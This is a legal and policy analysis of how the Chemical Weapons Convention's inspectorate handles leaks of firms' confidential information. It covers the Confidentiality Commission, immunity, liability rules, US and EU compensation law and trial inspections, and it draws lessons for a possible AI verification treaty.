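After a waiver, a state with a law that covers the case still has to bring it. If an inspector from Kenya visited a plant in Japan, wrote the report in The Hague and later sold the plant's secret to a company in Brazil, all four countries might claim jurisdiction. It is also possible that none would, because a country's law may not punish a theft of secrets that happened abroad, or may protect only its own firms. Under the Vienna Convention, diplomats at least remain subject to the courts of the country that sent them. The Verification Annex adopts the three paragraphs before that provision but omits the provision itself. States don't send inspectors in the way they send diplomats, so no country's courts are the natural place for a trial.

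Government experts knew about this gap before the treaty came into force. The OPCW Preparatory Commission, made up of the states that had signed the Convention, asked a group under Antony Taubman, an Australian official, to consider three matters: which courts should have jurisdiction after a waiver, including when several countries claim it; how national law should apply to other people who leak; and compensation. In its *Expert Group on Confidentiality Eighth Report* (1995), the group noted that it had received no further proposals on the last two. On the first, it agreed only on general wording for the draft policy and left the practical side for later. It stressed the need for "credible and reliable sanctions" after a serious breach, and warned that approving the draft would not make any of the three matters less urgent.

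More than twenty years later, the revised policy of 2017 still had the same gap. It presumes that once immunity is waived, legal proceedings will follow at the request of the Director-General or a state affected by the breach, and it directs governments to take the measures needed for this to happen. But it does not prescribe a particular law, and each government decides case by case whether its courts have jurisdiction. The Conference may consider proposals for a more consistent arrangement. If the suspect lives in a country outside the Convention, the Director-General can only ask the Executive Council or the Conference for permission to encourage that country to act.

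National laws may well fill the gap in some countries. A firm would have to find out which ones, and it cannot know in advance where a former inspector will settle.

### How the Confidentiality Commission works

The Confidentiality Commission has four members from each of the OPCW's five regional groups. Each State Party may nominate one citizen with experience in a relevant field, such as law, dispute resolution, data security or the chemical industry. The Conference appoints the members for two years, and they may serve up to three terms in a row. They act in a personal capacity and take no instructions from their governments. They may not hold any other office at the OPCW or have a financial interest linked to it, and they must disclose any conflict of interest in a particular case.

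The nationalities of the Commission's members may still matter to a firm. The OPCW's list for the May 2023 to April 2025 term includes members from Russia, Ukraine, China, Iran and Britain, but none from the United States. If an AI treaty copied this system, a commission with a Chinese member and no American one could judge a leak of an American developer's data.

The Commission can hear a dispute about a breach that involves both a State Party and the OPCW. Japan might claim, for example, that an inspector leaked a Japanese firm's process. Either the Director-General or one or more States Parties can start such a case. The Commission can also hear a dispute between two states if both agree. One state might accuse the other of passing a declaration to its own chemical companies, for instance. If the accused state refuses, the complainant can reach the Commission only by persuading the Conference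 to refer the dispute.

A referral could take a long time because the Conference normally meets once a year. In the OPCW's *Report of the First Meeting of the Commission* (1997), the Commission recommended that the Conference delegate referrals to the Executive Council, so that states would not have to call a special session. The OPCW's *Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission* (2013) still assign referrals to the Conference, and its *Amendments to the Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission* (2022) only updated cross-references to the policy.

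To start a case, a state submits a statement of claim that describes the leak, the damage, the remedy it wants and how the OPCW came to have the information. The other side has 30 days to reply. Within another 21 days, the chair must offer mediation by one or more members of the Commission. If the parties accept the mediator's proposals for the process, the mediator must bring them together within 15 days. Even if everyone keeps to these deadlines, the parties may not meet for about two months. If they settle, the Commission certifies the agreement.

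If mediation fails, the Commission can hold a hearing to establish the facts, and each party must prove those it relies on. With the parties' consent, it can instead appoint a five-member conciliation panel, with each party allowed to nominate one member. The Commission then has 30 days to issue a final report on whether there was a breach, who was responsible, how much damage it caused and what the parties should do about it. The Commission can make the Director-General open an inquiry or extend an earlier one, which gives it some control over the quality of the OPCW's own work. It can also order measures to protect evidence, at a plant or elsewhere, while the case continues.

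The Confidentiality Commission's report is not binding. A government or the OPCW, if found responsible for a leak, can reject the recommendations without penalty from the Commission. The Commission may pass the matter to the Conference, and may send its report to the Executive Council if the case is grave or urgent. Even so, a state may prefer to settle rather than have other governments learn that 20 independent experts found it at fault.

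A binding decision requires arbitration, and both sides must agree to arbitrate. The OPCW policy provides for arbitration only between two states. However, the OPCW procedures also refer to arbitration rules for disputes between states and international organisations, so the drafters may have thought that the OPCW itself could agree to a binding decision. The two texts are not entirely consistent, and a state in dispute with the OPCW should not count on arbitration.

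The Commission's registry, which receives claims, keeps the records and sends the parties their copies, is outside the OPCW. The members asked for this in 1997 because they thought that using the OPCW's legal office would create an appearance of conflict of interest in any dispute with the OPCW. They recommended the International Bureau of the Permanent Court of Arbitration, an intergovernmental organisation in The Hague that administers disputes between states. Melono dates the agreement with the Bureau to 1998.

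The Commission has probably never heard a real case, but the evidence for this is indirect. At its annual meeting in May 2024, Melono spoke of "any disputes that may arise", described the members as well equipped "if called upon", and mentioned no past dispute. That year the members practised conciliation and arbitration on an invented case, with help for the first time from staff of the Permanent Court of Arbitration. The Commission's annual reports are better evidence than a welcoming speech, because they must state which kinds of dispute it considered and how those disputes ended.

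The commission may have gone unused because there have been few serious leaks, because governments have settled matters quietly, or because they saw little point in a procedure that ends in a recommendation. The rehearsals keep the members familiar with the rules but cannot test whether a government would accept an unwelcome finding.

### What the firm can do itself

Throughout this procedure, the firm depends on a government to act for it. The table shows what is left for the firm to do at each stage.

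| Stage | Who has control | What the firm can do |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an inquiry | The Director-General, who must act if a State Party alleges a breach | Ask a government to make the allegation, or send the Director-General its evidence |
| Gathering evidence | The Director-General | Answer questions, if its government nominates a representative for consultation |
| Final report | The Director-General | Ask its government for whatever the government is free to pass on |
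| Waiver of immunity | The Director-General | Ask its government to press for one |
| Case before the Commission | A State Party, the Director-General or the Conference starts it | Ask the Commission to hear it as a third party |

The OPCW policy requires the Director-General to take firms' interests into account. The grounds for an inquiry include possible harm to a commercial body and an unfair advantage to one. A well-documented letter from the dye maker might therefore lead to an inquiry without its government's help. But the Director-General decides whether the evidence is sufficient, and the firm cannot appeal that decision.

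A multinational company may be able to ask more than one government to make an allegation. The policy refers to an allegation by "a State Party" and does not require the leaked information to have come from that state. If the country where the plant stands does not want a dispute with the OPCW, the parent company's home country could make the allegation instead. Its allegation might be less detailed, since the other government would hold the evidence of what inspectors saw. A firm with all its plants in one country has this option only if it can persuade a foreign government to take up its case.

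The Commission's power to hear third parties gives a firm its best chance to be heard. Under the OPCW procedures, the Commission may invite written or oral submissions from any third party that it thinks has a substantial interest in the case. Third parties need not be states, and a firm whose secret leaked would have an obvious interest. However, the firm has no right to an invitation, and the parties to the dispute receive everything it submits. If one of them is the state that the firm suspects of stealing its process, the firm may be unable to prove its case without revealing more of the secret to that state.

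The firm also has no veto over who examines its secret during a case. The Commission may appoint independent experts, and if they have to see a party's confidential information, that party has seven days to object to them. Because the party is the state, a chemist who the dye maker knows consults for its competitors could receive the file if the government failed to object in time.

The parties bear the costs of the case, so a government that goes to the Commission for one firm spends public money. This expense is another reason to hesitate, as is the diplomatic damage from accusing the OPCW or another state.

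### For and against this design

The argument for immunity is that without it, a firm secretly making a precursor for a weapons programme could accuse the inspectors of stealing trade secrets and ask a friendly local court to impound their samples until the case was over. The government would not have to obstruct the inspection openly. Even an honest court could delay an inspection for months, and inspectors who feared being sued might ask fewer questions. Immunity applies the same rule in 193 countries, including some whose courts do what the government wants.

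*Los privilegios e inmunidades de la Organización* (2015), a law article on the OPCW's privileges and immunities, argues that intrusive inspections put particular strain on inspection teams' immunities and on the protection of confidential information. It concludes that the OPCW has protected its immunities adequately, with almost no legal conflicts. This is good for inspectors' independence, but it is harder to interpret for firms, because the lack of conflicts may partly reflect their inability to bring a case.

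The rule that only states may complain is also defensible. The Convention is an agreement between states, and a government can filter out weak complaints and consider the firm's interest alongside its own knowledge of the inspection. If thousands of plant owners could demand inquiries, some would do so to delay or discredit inspections.

The main objection is that too much depends on the Director-General, who is responsible for keeping firms' secrets safe, investigates when staff fail to do so, punishes them and decides whether a court may try them. A public trial would embarrass the organisation and might make governments less willing to admit inspectors. A Director-General could honestly believe that a quiet dismissal was better for the Convention, and the Verification Annex permits this reasoning, because it allows immunity to be waived only if that would not harm the Convention's implementation.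 The Commission's members worried about a conflict of interest even over who should keep their records, and that worry applies with more force to an inquiry into the OPCW's own staff.

States can check the Director-General by forcing an inquiry, demanding the full report or going to the Commission, but firms have no such powers. An inspector can appeal against a disciplinary penalty or a waiver of immunity, while a firm whose secret the inspector sold has no right of appeal. The need for independence is a reason to keep courts in the inspected country from judging inspectors, but it does not really justify this difference, because a neutral tribunal could hear a firm's complaint without giving any government power over inspections. However, more people would then have access to the secret, and the tribunal would probably receive many weak claims.

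How much this matters depends on the firm's relations with its government. A chemical company can often expect its government's support, since the dispute is small and the jobs are at home. An AI company's complaint might arrive during delicate talks with the suspect's home state, and the company's government might decide that the treaty mattered more than one firm's secret. Delay could have the same effect as a refusal. The Director-General may not have to give a progress report until three months into an inquiry, and a case before the Commission takes at least a few months more. AI models become outdated so quickly that a rival could have had most of the commercial benefit of a stolen one by the time the Commission issued its recommendations.

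## What a firm could recover after a leak

A firm that loses money through a leak cannot get compensation from the OPCW, the inspectorate for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under paragraph 22 of the Convention's Confidentiality Annex, the organisation "shall not be held liable" for any breach of confidentiality by the Technical Secretariat's staff. The inspector who leaked the information may be immune, and could rarely pay for a large loss anyway. The other possible sources of compensation are governments and the rival that received the secret, and what a firm can get from them depends largely on national law.

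### How far paragraph 22 reaches

Paragraph 22 covers only breaches by the Secretariat's staff, so it would not cover a member of the Confidentiality Commission who leaked a case file. Whether it covers theft by hackers is less clear. A hacker is not a member of staff, but if someone in the Secretariat had left a server unprotected, the OPCW could argue that this was the real breach and that paragraph 22 applied.

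Without paragraph 22, the OPCW would probably have to pay for some leaks. The general rules are in *Draft articles on the responsibility of international organizations, with commentaries* (2011), by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. An organisation is responsible when its staff, acting in their official capacity, break one of its international obligations, even if they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. It must then compensate for the damage, including any lost profits that the claimant can establish. If an inspector carelessly sent the dye maker's catalyst recipe to the wrong government, the OPCW would probably be responsible. If the inspector sold the recipe for private gain, the OPCW's responsibility would be harder to show, because the sale would not easily count as an official act, though the OPCW might still be at fault for poor supervision.

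However, under article 64, special rules take precedence, and an organisation's own rules can be special rules in its relations with its members. Paragraph 22 is part of the Convention, so all 193 States Parties have accepted it. The word "liable" could refer only to claims in national courts, which would leave the OPCW responsible to states under international law. The International Law Commission does treat liability under national law as a separate subject. But this reading would give paragraph 22 little effect, because immunity already keeps most claims out of national courts.

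A state outside the Convention has not accepted paragraph 22, and the commentary confirms that an organisation's rules do not in themselves bind non-members. Israel, which has signed the Convention but not ratified it, might therefore bring a claim for an Israeli company whose German plant's secrets had leaked. The claim would probably fail, because Israel would have to show that the OPCW owed it a duty of secrecy, and that duty comes from a treaty to which Israel is not a party.

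The articles offer little to the firm. They set out what an organisation owes to states and other organisations, and leave open any rights that private parties may have. The commentary's two examples of such rights concern the organisation's own employees and people harmed by peacekeepers. The United Nations compensated Belgian, Swiss, Greek and other nationals for damage from its operation in the Congo in the 1960s, through agreements with their governments. Paragraph 22 does not prevent the OPCW from making a similar voluntary payment, but its member states would have to fund it.

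According to the International Law Commission, member states would have no duty to compensate a firm merely because the OPCW could not pay, and the OPCW took the same view while the Commission's articles were being prepared. A loss of 200 million dollars would be about twice the OPCW's annual budget, so legal responsibility without a fund behind it would be worth little to a firm. Members would be responsible, however, if they accepted responsibility or led the injured party to rely on it. The commentary mentions a small membership as one factor that might support such reliance, but does not presume reliance on that basis. This exception could matter for an AI treaty between two or three powers, but hardly for one with 193 members.

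Nuclear safeguards have no equivalent of paragraph 22. Under the IAEA's 1972 model agreement, a state and the Agency settle claims for damage from safeguards under international law, except for damage from nuclear accidents. In a June 1970 note quoted by the International Law Commission, the Agency's Director General accepted that reparation could mean restoring the earlier situation or paying compensation. The operator of a centrifuge plant would still need its government to make the claim, but that government would have a legal basis for asking the Agency to pay.

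Little practice supports any of this law. The International Law Commission concedes that several of its articles rest on limited practice and do not necessarily carry the same authority as the corresponding rules for states. None of the practice it cites on compensation concerns a leaked trade secret.

### Claims against the United States

American firms can also sue the United States, which can be liable under section 103 of the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 (22 U.S.C. § 6713) for harm that OPCW inspectors do to them. *Executive Order 13128* (1999) divides the work of carrying out the Act among government departments. Section 103 allows two kinds of claim.

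The first is for a taking. Under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, the government must pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, and a trade secret can be property. A leak by an inspector would not normally qualify, because the inspector does not work for the United States and has no authority to leak anything. The Act removes both difficulties by treating whatever inspectors do under the Convention, or "under the color of" it (with the appearance of its authority), as an act of the United States for a public purpose.

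The firm must notify the State Department, the US National Authority, at least a year before filing the claim in the Court of Federal Claims. During that year the department must seek redress through diplomacy, the Convention's procedures and any other means it considers appropriate. The year does not count towards any time limit for suing. The firm can also bring claims of up to $10,000 in a federal district court.

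In court, the firm must first make a prima facie case that an OPCW official or inspector took or disclosed its proprietary information without authorisation. The government then has to disprove the claim. To decide whether the firm has made that case, the court considers factors including the information's value, availability and significance, how far it is based on patents, trade secrets or other protected intellectual property, and whether the technology emerged elsewhere a reasonable time after the inspection. If a foreign factory started using the dye maker's catalyst a year after a visit, that would count in the firm's favour.

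The shift in the burden of proof is probably the most valuable part of the Act for a firm. The best evidence of who opened a file is in the OPCW's access records in The Hague, which a firm cannot compel the OPCW to produce. Once the firm has made its initial case, the burden moves to the government, so the lack of those records weakens the government's case rather than the firm's.

The second kind of claim is for a tort, a civil wrong such as the misuse of a trade secret. The firm brings it in a federal district court, and it can cover acts by American officials as well as OPCW staff. The firm does not have to give a year's notice, but the burden of proof does not shift. The United States may not defend against either kind of claim by pleading sovereign immunity, the rule that normally prevents people from suing a government without its consent.

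Whether the firm claims a taking or sues in tort affects how much it can recover. Compensation for a taking is normally based on the property's market value, which for a secret is roughly what a willing buyer would have paid for it. Lost profits are usually available only in tort. A secret that no one has offered for sale is hard to value, so a firm with good sales records might prefer the tort claim despite the heavier burden of proof.

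It is unclear whether the Act covers a former inspector who sells a recipe after leaving the OPCW. The inspector learned the secret under the Convention, but the sale may not be "under the color of" it. No reported judgment seems to settle the point, or to address any leak by an OPCW inspector under this section.

American firms can also sue a foreign person or company that acquires, receives or uses their property through an inspector's wrongdoing. This is useful if the defendant has money in the United States. The provision does not mention foreign governments, so it does not help a firm whose secret has gone to a foreign ministry.

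### Recoupment and sanctions

The Act makes it American policy to recover whatever the Treasury pays. If an inspector acted at the behest of his or her own government and that government refuses to reimburse the United States, the Attorney General can sue it in the federal district court in Washington. The Attorney General may also bring the claim in foreign courts or before an international tribunal, although no tribunal has automatic jurisdiction over it.

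Once a court has held the United States liable for a foreign inspector's conduct, the inspector faces at least ten years of sanctions, which are meant to add pressure. American banks may not lend to the inspector, exporters may not sell him or her controlled goods, and the President must block the inspector's property under US jurisdiction. The same penalties apply to a foreign company that knowingly encouraged the leak. Some of the measures, such as the loss of landing rights for private aircraft, suit companies or governments better than individuals.

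These sanctions apply to careless and dishonest inspectors alike if the United States has had to pay for the leak. The government may suspend them if it receives full compensation, but an inspector who earned $130,000 a year would need more than 1,500 years' salary to repay $200 million. Visa bans are narrower and apply to OPCW staff who wilfully disclosed information, people who trade in stolen American secrets, and certain company officers and relatives.

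A foreign country that knowingly encouraged the leak faces at least five years of sanctions, including an end to arms sales and most aid. The President must first determine that there is persuasive evidence of this, and can waive the sanctions if national security requires it. They are therefore a doubtful deterrent to a major power. An American president in the middle of talks with China, for example, could waive them on national security grounds.

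The United States has to pay a successful claimant whether or not it recovers the money. If it does not recover the money, American taxpayers bear the cost of a leak by someone who does not work for their government.

### The Senate's conditions

The U.S. Senate (1997) had already put pressure on the OPCW when it approved the Convention. Condition 16 of its resolution applies if the President finds persuasive evidence that an OPCW employee wilfully disclosed American confidential business information and that an American person or company lost money as a result. The President must notify Congress within 30 days of the government receiving the evidence, and then has 270 days to certify that the Director-General has waived the employee's immunity.

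If the President cannot certify that the immunity has been waived, the United States must withhold half of each annual contribution to the OPCW's regular budget. Payment resumes when the immunity is waived, or when the President certifies that the matter has been resolved to the injured American's satisfaction. The second condition gives the firm some leverage over the OPCW that the Convention does not. A similar penalty applies if a breach involves both a state and the OPCW and the President cannot certify that the Confidentiality Commission has been established to consider it.

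The United States is responsible for about 22% of the OPCW's assessed budget, so half its contribution is roughly €9 million a year. The threat of withholding that sum could persuade a Director-General to waive one person's immunity, which costs the organisation nothing directly, but it would not persuade member states to pay a firm $200 million. The threat is also weaker if the United States is already behind with its dues, as it was in November 2026.

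Condition 16 is narrower than the 1998 Act. It covers only wilful disclosure, while the Act's compensation provisions can also apply to carelessness. The Act treats business information as American if it came from an American person, or if it came through the US government or an inspection on American territory. The Senate's condition requires both, so an American company whose secret leaked after an inspection of its Belgian plant would probably not benefit from it.

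The firm cannot trigger the condition itself, because the condition requires a finding by the President. Clinton (1997), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, welcomed the Senate's vote of 74 to 26 and promised to implement its 28 conditions, but "without prejudice" to his constitutional powers over diplomacy and treaties, which left him some discretion. A later president who did not want a public dispute with the OPCW could make the same reservation.

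Other countries offer firms less. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 makes it a crime to disclose information about a business obtained under the Act or the Convention, except for certain purposes or with the consent of whoever runs the business. Offenders can go to prison for up to two years. The Act does not make the British state pay for a leak by an OPCW inspector, and the inspector's immunity could prevent a prosecution. A British dye maker would have to rely on the ordinary law of confidence, under which it could sue the competitor that received the recipe, or the British government if a British official was to blame.

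### Suing the organisation in an American court

A 2019 Supreme Court decision seemed to make it easier to sue international organisations in the United States. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*, farmers and fishermen from Gujarat, India, sued the World Bank Group's private-sector lender, which had lent $450 million for a coal-fired power plant that they blamed for polluting their land and water. The lender claimed the almost absolute immunity that foreign governments had in 1945, when Congress passed the International Organizations Immunities Act. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the Court held instead that the Act gives organisations the same immunity that foreign governments have today, and those governments can be sued over some of their commercial activities.

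The decision is relevant to the OPCW because *Executive Order 13049* (Clinton, 1997) designated it as an organisation covered by the 1945 Act. But the order also preserved any immunities that the OPCW has under the Convention. Article VIII gives it the immunities it needs for its functions, which surely include inspecting plants and handling the results. The OPCW would rely on these immunities first. The Supreme Court confirmed that the 1945 Act contains only default rules, from which an organisation's founding treaty can depart.

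Even under the default rules, the firm would need an exception to immunity. The exception for commercial activity depends on the nature of the act, and American courts ask whether a private business could have done the same thing. Inspecting a factory under a treaty is not a commercial act. If the firm relied instead on the sale of its recipe, which is commercial, the OPCW would reply that the inspector was acting for personal gain and not on its behalf.

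A separate exception covers some torts that damage property in the United States, if an employee committed them in the course of their duties. Several courts have required the whole tort to take place in the United States, so a firm might not meet this test if an inspector copied its file in Texas and disclosed it in The Hague. The exception also excludes decisions that involve official discretion, which could include how to store files or supervise staff.

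The plaintiffs in *Jam* won in the Supreme Court in 2019 but lost their case in 2021, when the federal appeals court in Washington held that the lender was still immune because their claim was essentially about conduct in India. A chemical or AI company with a plant in the United States would have a closer American connection, but it would still have to overcome the Convention's own immunities.

If the court nevertheless heard the case, the OPCW could plead paragraph 22 as a defence. If the OPCW lost, the firm would have to find OPCW property that an American court could seize, but the organisation's headquarters and most of its assets are in the Netherlands. An American firm has a much better prospect under the 1998 Act, because the defendant under that Act is solvent and cannot plead immunity.

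### When the firm's own government leaks

Firms that send data through their own government also have to consider a leak there. Three bodies of American law with different functions are relevant to such a leak.

The US Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets they learn in their work, unless the law authorises the disclosure. An offender loses their job and can face a fine and up to a year in prison, but the Act gives the firm no compensation. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that companies cannot sue under the Act. They can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release their information, but this helps only if they hear of the decision in time.

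Anyone, including a firm's competitors, can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, but agencies may withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that they obtained from a person or company. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court extended this exemption to information that a business keeps private and gives the government under an assurance of privacy, even if disclosure would not cause substantial competitive harm. The exemption does not prevent agencies from sharing the information with each other or with a treaty organisation.

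The government can also disclose chemical firms' confidential business information in the national interest. Under the executive order printed in the U.S. Code, the National Authority decides this with other departments. The order forbids disclosure that would harm national security or law enforcement, but does not mention harm to the firm.

The third is the constitutional right to compensation for a taking, which the Supreme Court applied to trade secrets in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23 million on health, safety and environmental studies of its pesticides, and had to submit them to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for permission to sell the products. The EPA could use the studies to assess competitors' applications, and could make some of the studies public. The Court accepted that the data were property under the law of Missouri, where Monsanto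 was based. Whether the government had taken the data depended mainly on what Monsanto could reasonably expect when it submitted them.

The Court divided the data by when Monsanto had submitted them. Before October 1972, the pesticide law did not guarantee secrecy, so Monsanto could not count on it. From then until September 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that a firm marked as trade secrets. If the EPA disclosed such data, or used them in ways the law had excluded, this could be a taking, and Monsanto could claim compensation. After September 1978, a revised law specified in advance how the EPA might use and disclose firms' data. Monsanto had accepted those terms in return for permission to sell, so it had no claim for data submitted under them.

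The strength of a firm's claim would therefore depend heavily on the wording of the AI reporting law. If the law promised confidentiality without reservation, a firm whose training method the government later published would have a strong claim. If it allowed disclosure in the national interest, the government could argue that the firm had known the terms. The firm would reply that it had no real choice. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to hand over ingredient lists that the state could then publish. The court did not consider permission to keep selling a lawful product enough compensation for losing valuable secrets.

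Chemical firms have an additional safeguard. Section 102 of the 1998 Act, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, bars the government from making a federal contract or benefit conditional on anyone waiving a constitutional right for purposes related to the Act or the Convention. An agency could not, for example, require a company that wanted a defence contract to give up its right to compensation for a leak. AI companies would want a similar rule, because many sell to the government.

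*Monsanto* is less useful if an official leaks a secret without permission, because ordinary takings law usually requires an authorised act. The firm could then try the Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows claims for some wrongs by federal employees in the course of their work. In *Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals v. FDA* (2005), a drug maker alleged that the Food and Drug Administration had put its manufacturing secrets on the agency's website. The government argued that the disclosure was within the agency's discretion, and the law allows no damages for discretionary decisions. The federal appeals court in Washington let the claim proceed, because officials have no discretion to break the Trade Secrets Act. An official who stole the data and sold them privately would probably be acting outside their job, and the government might then avoid liability.

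### How the European Union accepts liability

International organisations can accept liability without losing their independence. Under Article 340 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), the Union must compensate for damage caused by its institutions or its staff in the performance of their duties. A firm can bring a claim before the Union's courts in Luxembourg without its government's support. It must show a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects individuals, and actual damage caused directly by that breach. A firm can rely on Article 339, which expressly requires officials not to disclose information about businesses, including their commercial relations and costs.

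The best-known case on a breach of confidence is *Adams v Commission* (1985). Stanley Adams worked for the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche. He secretly gave the European Commission documents about the company's anti-competitive practices and asked it not to reveal his name. During the investigation, Commission officials gave the company copies of documents from which it could identify him. The Commission also failed to warn him when it learned that the company might seek his prosecution. Swiss police arrested Adams when he returned to Switzerland, and a court convicted him of economic espionage.

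The European Court of Justice held that the Commission had broken its duty of confidentiality to Adams and had to compensate him. It halved the damages because Adams had also been careless. He had not warned the Commission that the documents could identify him, and he had gone back to Switzerland without asking about the risk. Although the secret was a person's identity rather than a production process, the same reasoning might reduce the compensation of a firm that failed to mark a file as confidential.

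Awards for breaches of secrecy can be small. In *Idromacchine v Commission* (2011), an Italian manufacturer complained that the Commission had named it in a published decision and accused it of supplying defective tanks. The court agreed that this breached professional secrecy and awarded €20,000 for damage to the firm's reputation. It rejected the much larger claim for financial losses, which shows that such losses can be hard to prove.

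Euratom, whose inspectors visit European enrichment plants alongside the IAEA's, accepts liability in much the same terms as the Union. If a Euratom inspector leaked a centrifuge design, the plant's operator could sue in Luxembourg directly, whereas if an IAEA inspector leaked it, the operator would need its government to pursue the Agency. The Euratom Treaty also requires member states to treat leaks by officials as offences under their own secrecy laws, and to prosecute offenders within their jurisdiction at the request of the Commission or an affected member state. These duties fill much of the jurisdictional gap in the OPCW's rules.

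The European Union can accept liability because its members have already accepted a common court and pay into a budget large enough to cover most claims. The United States and China share no such court. An AI treaty could still create a tribunal to hear firms' claims and a fund to pay them, but both governments would have to let the tribunal examine evidence about their officials.

### A hypothetical loss of 200 million dollars

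In a hypothetical case, an AI treaty gives inspectors access to an American developer's training code at a data centre in Texas. The developer also sends a description of its training method to the US government, which passes a summary to the other member states. Six months later, a foreign competitor uses the method to train a similar model and sells access to it at half the developer's price. The developer loses $120 million in profit in the first year and $80 million in the second.

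Suppose first that an inspector leaked the method, that the treaty copies paragraph 22, and that the head of the inspectorate does not waive immunity. The developer then cannot claim from the inspectorate or, in practice, from the inspector. It can still sue the competitor under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which covers theft abroad if someone carried out part of it in the United States. Copying the code in Texas would meet this test. The developer must prove that it took reasonable measures to keep the method secret, and that the competitor knew or should have known that someone had obtained it improperly. It could claim its losses and any further gain to the competitor, plus up to twice that total if the theft was wilful and malicious. It would struggle to collect the money if the competitor has no assets in a country that will enforce the judgment.

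If Congress extended section 103 of the 1998 Act to the AI treaty, the developer could sue the United States instead. In a tort claim, it could seek the full 200 million dollars. If the government persuaded the court that other laboratories would have found the same method within a year, the court could award only the first year's 120 million. In a claim for a taking, the award would depend on what the method was worth on the day of the leak, which might be more or less than either sum.

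The developer's own government might also be responsible for the leak. If an agency deliberately published the method after promising to keep it secret, the developer would have a takings claim under *Monsanto*. If an official carelessly posted it online, the developer would have a better chance under the Federal Tort Claims Act. If the government sent other states only what the treaty required, and the law allowed this, the developer would probably recover nothing from the United States because it had known about the arrangement in advance.

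The third possibility is that another member state passed its copy of the summary to the competitor. Foreign governments are normally immune in American courts, and the exception for commercial activity may not cover espionage. In *Broidy Capital Management v. Qatar* (2020), a federal appeals court in California held that Qatar was immune from a claim that its agents had hacked an American businessman's emails, because spying is not a commercial activity. The developer could still sue the competitor. It could also ask the American government to raise the matter with the other government, but the American government might refuse, and an agreement between the two governments might not include money for the developer.

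| Who leaked | Whom the developer can sue | What it must prove | What it may recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| An international inspector | The competitor; the United States only if Congress extended the 1998 Act | Against the competitor: reasonable secrecy measures, and that it knew or should have known of the theft. Against the United States, for a taking: a prima facie case of an unauthorised leak by the inspectorate's staff | From the competitor: losses and its further gains, up to three times in total for wilful and malicious theft, if collectable. From the United States: up to $200 million in tort, or the method's market value for a taking |
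| Its own government | The United States; also a competitor that knew of a wrongful leak | For deliberate publication: a promise of secrecy that it could reasonably rely on. For carelessness: a wrong by an employee in the course of their work | Market value for a taking; up to $200 million in tort; probably nothing for sharing that the law allowed |
| Another member state | The competitor; the foreign state only if an exception to immunity applies | That the competitor knew or should have known of the theft; against the state, also a commercial act or tort within the exceptions | Losses and gains from the competitor, if collectable; from the state, probably only what the US government negotiates |

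The developer may not know who leaked the method. The inspectors, the US government and the other member states all had some version of it, and each can blame the others. A leaked detail that appeared only in the code would point to the inspectors, but one found in every copy would do little to identify the source. The 1998 Act reduces this problem because the United States can be liable for both its own officials and the inspectors. But the provision that shifts the burden of proof mentions only the inspectorate's staff, and the Act does not make the United States pay for what another government does with its copy.

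## What trial inspections showed about losing secrets

Because a firm can expect so little compensation after a leak, it needs to know beforehand what inspectors could learn from a visit. Governments tried to find this out through national trial inspections while they were negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention. In each trial, officials and experts tried out the draft rules at a factory or military site in their own country. Many governments reported their experience to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where the negotiations took place.

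*Implementation of a Treaty Banning Chemical Weapons* (Ross, Sams and Wright, 1991) is an analysis for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency of more than 40 trials at military and civilian sites. United Nations records list a New Zealand trial and two practice challenge inspections by Germany and Britain among the reports of February 1991. Other United Nations records show that Australia reported a year later on a trial at a plant in one of the less sensitive industrial categories.

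Governments also used the trials to learn how long a visit would take and how many inspectors it would need. Partly on this basis, Ross and colleagues estimated that a plant with Schedule 2 chemicals would require 25 inspector-days a year. The OPCW's visits to such plants in 2024 took about 18 inspector-days each, so the trials seem to have given a fair idea of how much time inspectors would spend looking around.

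### An engineer with orders to spy

The third American trial, at a Monsanto plant in Luling, Louisiana, was the most direct test of whether inspections would reveal trade secrets. The plant made the herbicide glyphosate. Pesticide plants interest chemical weapons inspectors because pesticides and chemical weapons can have similar chemistry. A German chemist, for example, discovered the nerve agent tabun in 1936 while looking for insecticides.

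*The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes a trial inspection of the Luling plant. The inspection team included a Monsanto chemical engineer who did not know how the plant worked and was told to collect as much useful proprietary information as he could. From the equipment and plant records, he worked out enough about the production process to save a competitor significant time and money.

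The agency thought this might be a worst case. The engineer did nothing but spy for two and a half days, while a real inspector would have had other work to do, and his escorts watched him less closely than they watched the rest of the team. He also had more time than inspectors get on most visits. The Convention lets them stay for up to 96 hours at a Schedule 2 plant, but normally for only 24 hours at Schedule 3 plants and other chemical production facilities, where most industry inspections take place.

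In other ways, the test may have understated the risk to the plant. An industrial-security expert told the Office of Technology Assessment that a real spy would arrive with extensive knowledge of the plant and a list of specific questions. A spy could also fill gaps on a second visit, since the Convention allows most commercial plants to be routinely inspected up to twice a year. Rivals also have other sources of information. In a 1992 study for the American chemical industry, SRI International found that a trained engineer could reconstruct a company's technology by combining individually harmless pieces of information.

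It is hard to estimate Monsanto's potential loss from the word "significant" alone. A stronger test would have asked one new team to design the process from the engineer's notes and another to design it from public information alone. The difference in time and cost between the two teams would have been a rough measure of the loss.

### Where the secrets are

The engineer needed both the equipment and the records, and a visit is probably dangerous because it combines the two. An inspector who has seen both the vessels and the piping diagram can judge the vessels' size and estimate the flow through them. The table lists the main sources of exposure that the Office of Technology Assessment identified, with possible protections and their limits.

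| What inspectors see | What a rival could learn | Possible protection | Limit of the protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping papers and container labels | Raw materials, their purity and who supplies them | Remove the papers; cover the labels | Inspectors must still be able to identify listed chemicals |
| Instrument panels | The exact temperature and pressure of a process | Cover the panel or single gauges | A cover can get in the operators' way |
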